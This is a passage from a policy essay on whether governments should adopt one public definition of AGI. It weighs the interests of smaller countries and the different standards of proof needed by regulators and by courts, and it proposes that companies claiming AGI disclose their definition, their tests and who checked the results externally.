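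Aguilera Briones is mainly concerned with countries that have to use definitions written elsewhere. The nineteen countries in a Latin American AI index produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive only about 1.12% of global investment in AI. Most could not build a leading model, but they could afford the expertise to examine an imported definition, refuse parts of it and explain why. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their AGI clause when it stopped suiting them, but a government that had copied the same definition into its laws would have had no say in the change.

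A government could also hand the definition to a favoured domestic company or ministry with interests of its own, so Aguilera Briones wants the same audit to apply at home. Shared international standards help small countries by making test results comparable across borders and saving each country the cost of writing its own. Aguilera Briones accepts such standards as long as a country can still challenge them.

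### One public definition, or rules that do without one?

An agreed public definition would help most where people have already made promises that refer to AGI, as OpenAI did in its mission and charter. It would also make claims easier to compare. If every developer had to use the same tasks and the same human comparison group, a company that announced AGI would be making a factual statement that others could check, and investors could sue if it was false.

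Governments would find it difficult to agree on a definition of AGI, because any choice would favour some companies over others. They would also have to revise the tests for AGI as models learned to pass them, and each revision would restart the argument.

A single definition would also have to serve purposes that need different standards of proof. Someone who pays out money under a contract wants to be reasonably sure that the condition has been met. Someone who is trying to prevent a disaster should act much earlier. Suppose needless precautions would cost $1 billion and failing to take necessary ones would cost $20 billion. If *p* is the chance that a system is dangerous, taking precautions is the cheaper choice when

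20*p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

or when *p* is more than 1/21, about 5%. A regulator with these costs should act at a 6% chance, while a judge in an ordinary contract case would want a probability above 50%. An official finding that a system "is AGI" would come too late for the regulator if it used the judge's standard, and too early for the judge if it used the regulator's.

Dangerous and general abilities can also arrive separately. A model that is excellent at breaking into computers but has no long-term memory would fail the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, and a government that waited for AGI before regulating would have no rule for it. A slow but very broad system might meet the definition and pose little danger. For safety, it is better to base developers' duties on things like cyber capability, computing power and the scale of possible harm. The existing laws do this, although their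 thresholds are imperfect and regulators depend heavily on information from the developers.

Rules of this kind leave claims about AGI unchecked, even though those claims can influence share prices, public policy and people's choice of career. Regulators could address these claims without choosing a definition for everyone. They could require a company that tells the public or its investors that it has built AGI to state which definition it is using, which tests it ran, including those the system failed, and who outside the company checked the results. Companies would be tempted to choose an easy definition, but readers could see that they had, and a competitor could point out that its own model had met the same definition years earlier. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have welcomed reporters to the AGI era, but it would have had to tell them whether it meant AGI as described in its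 charter and whether it had tested Astra on GDPval.
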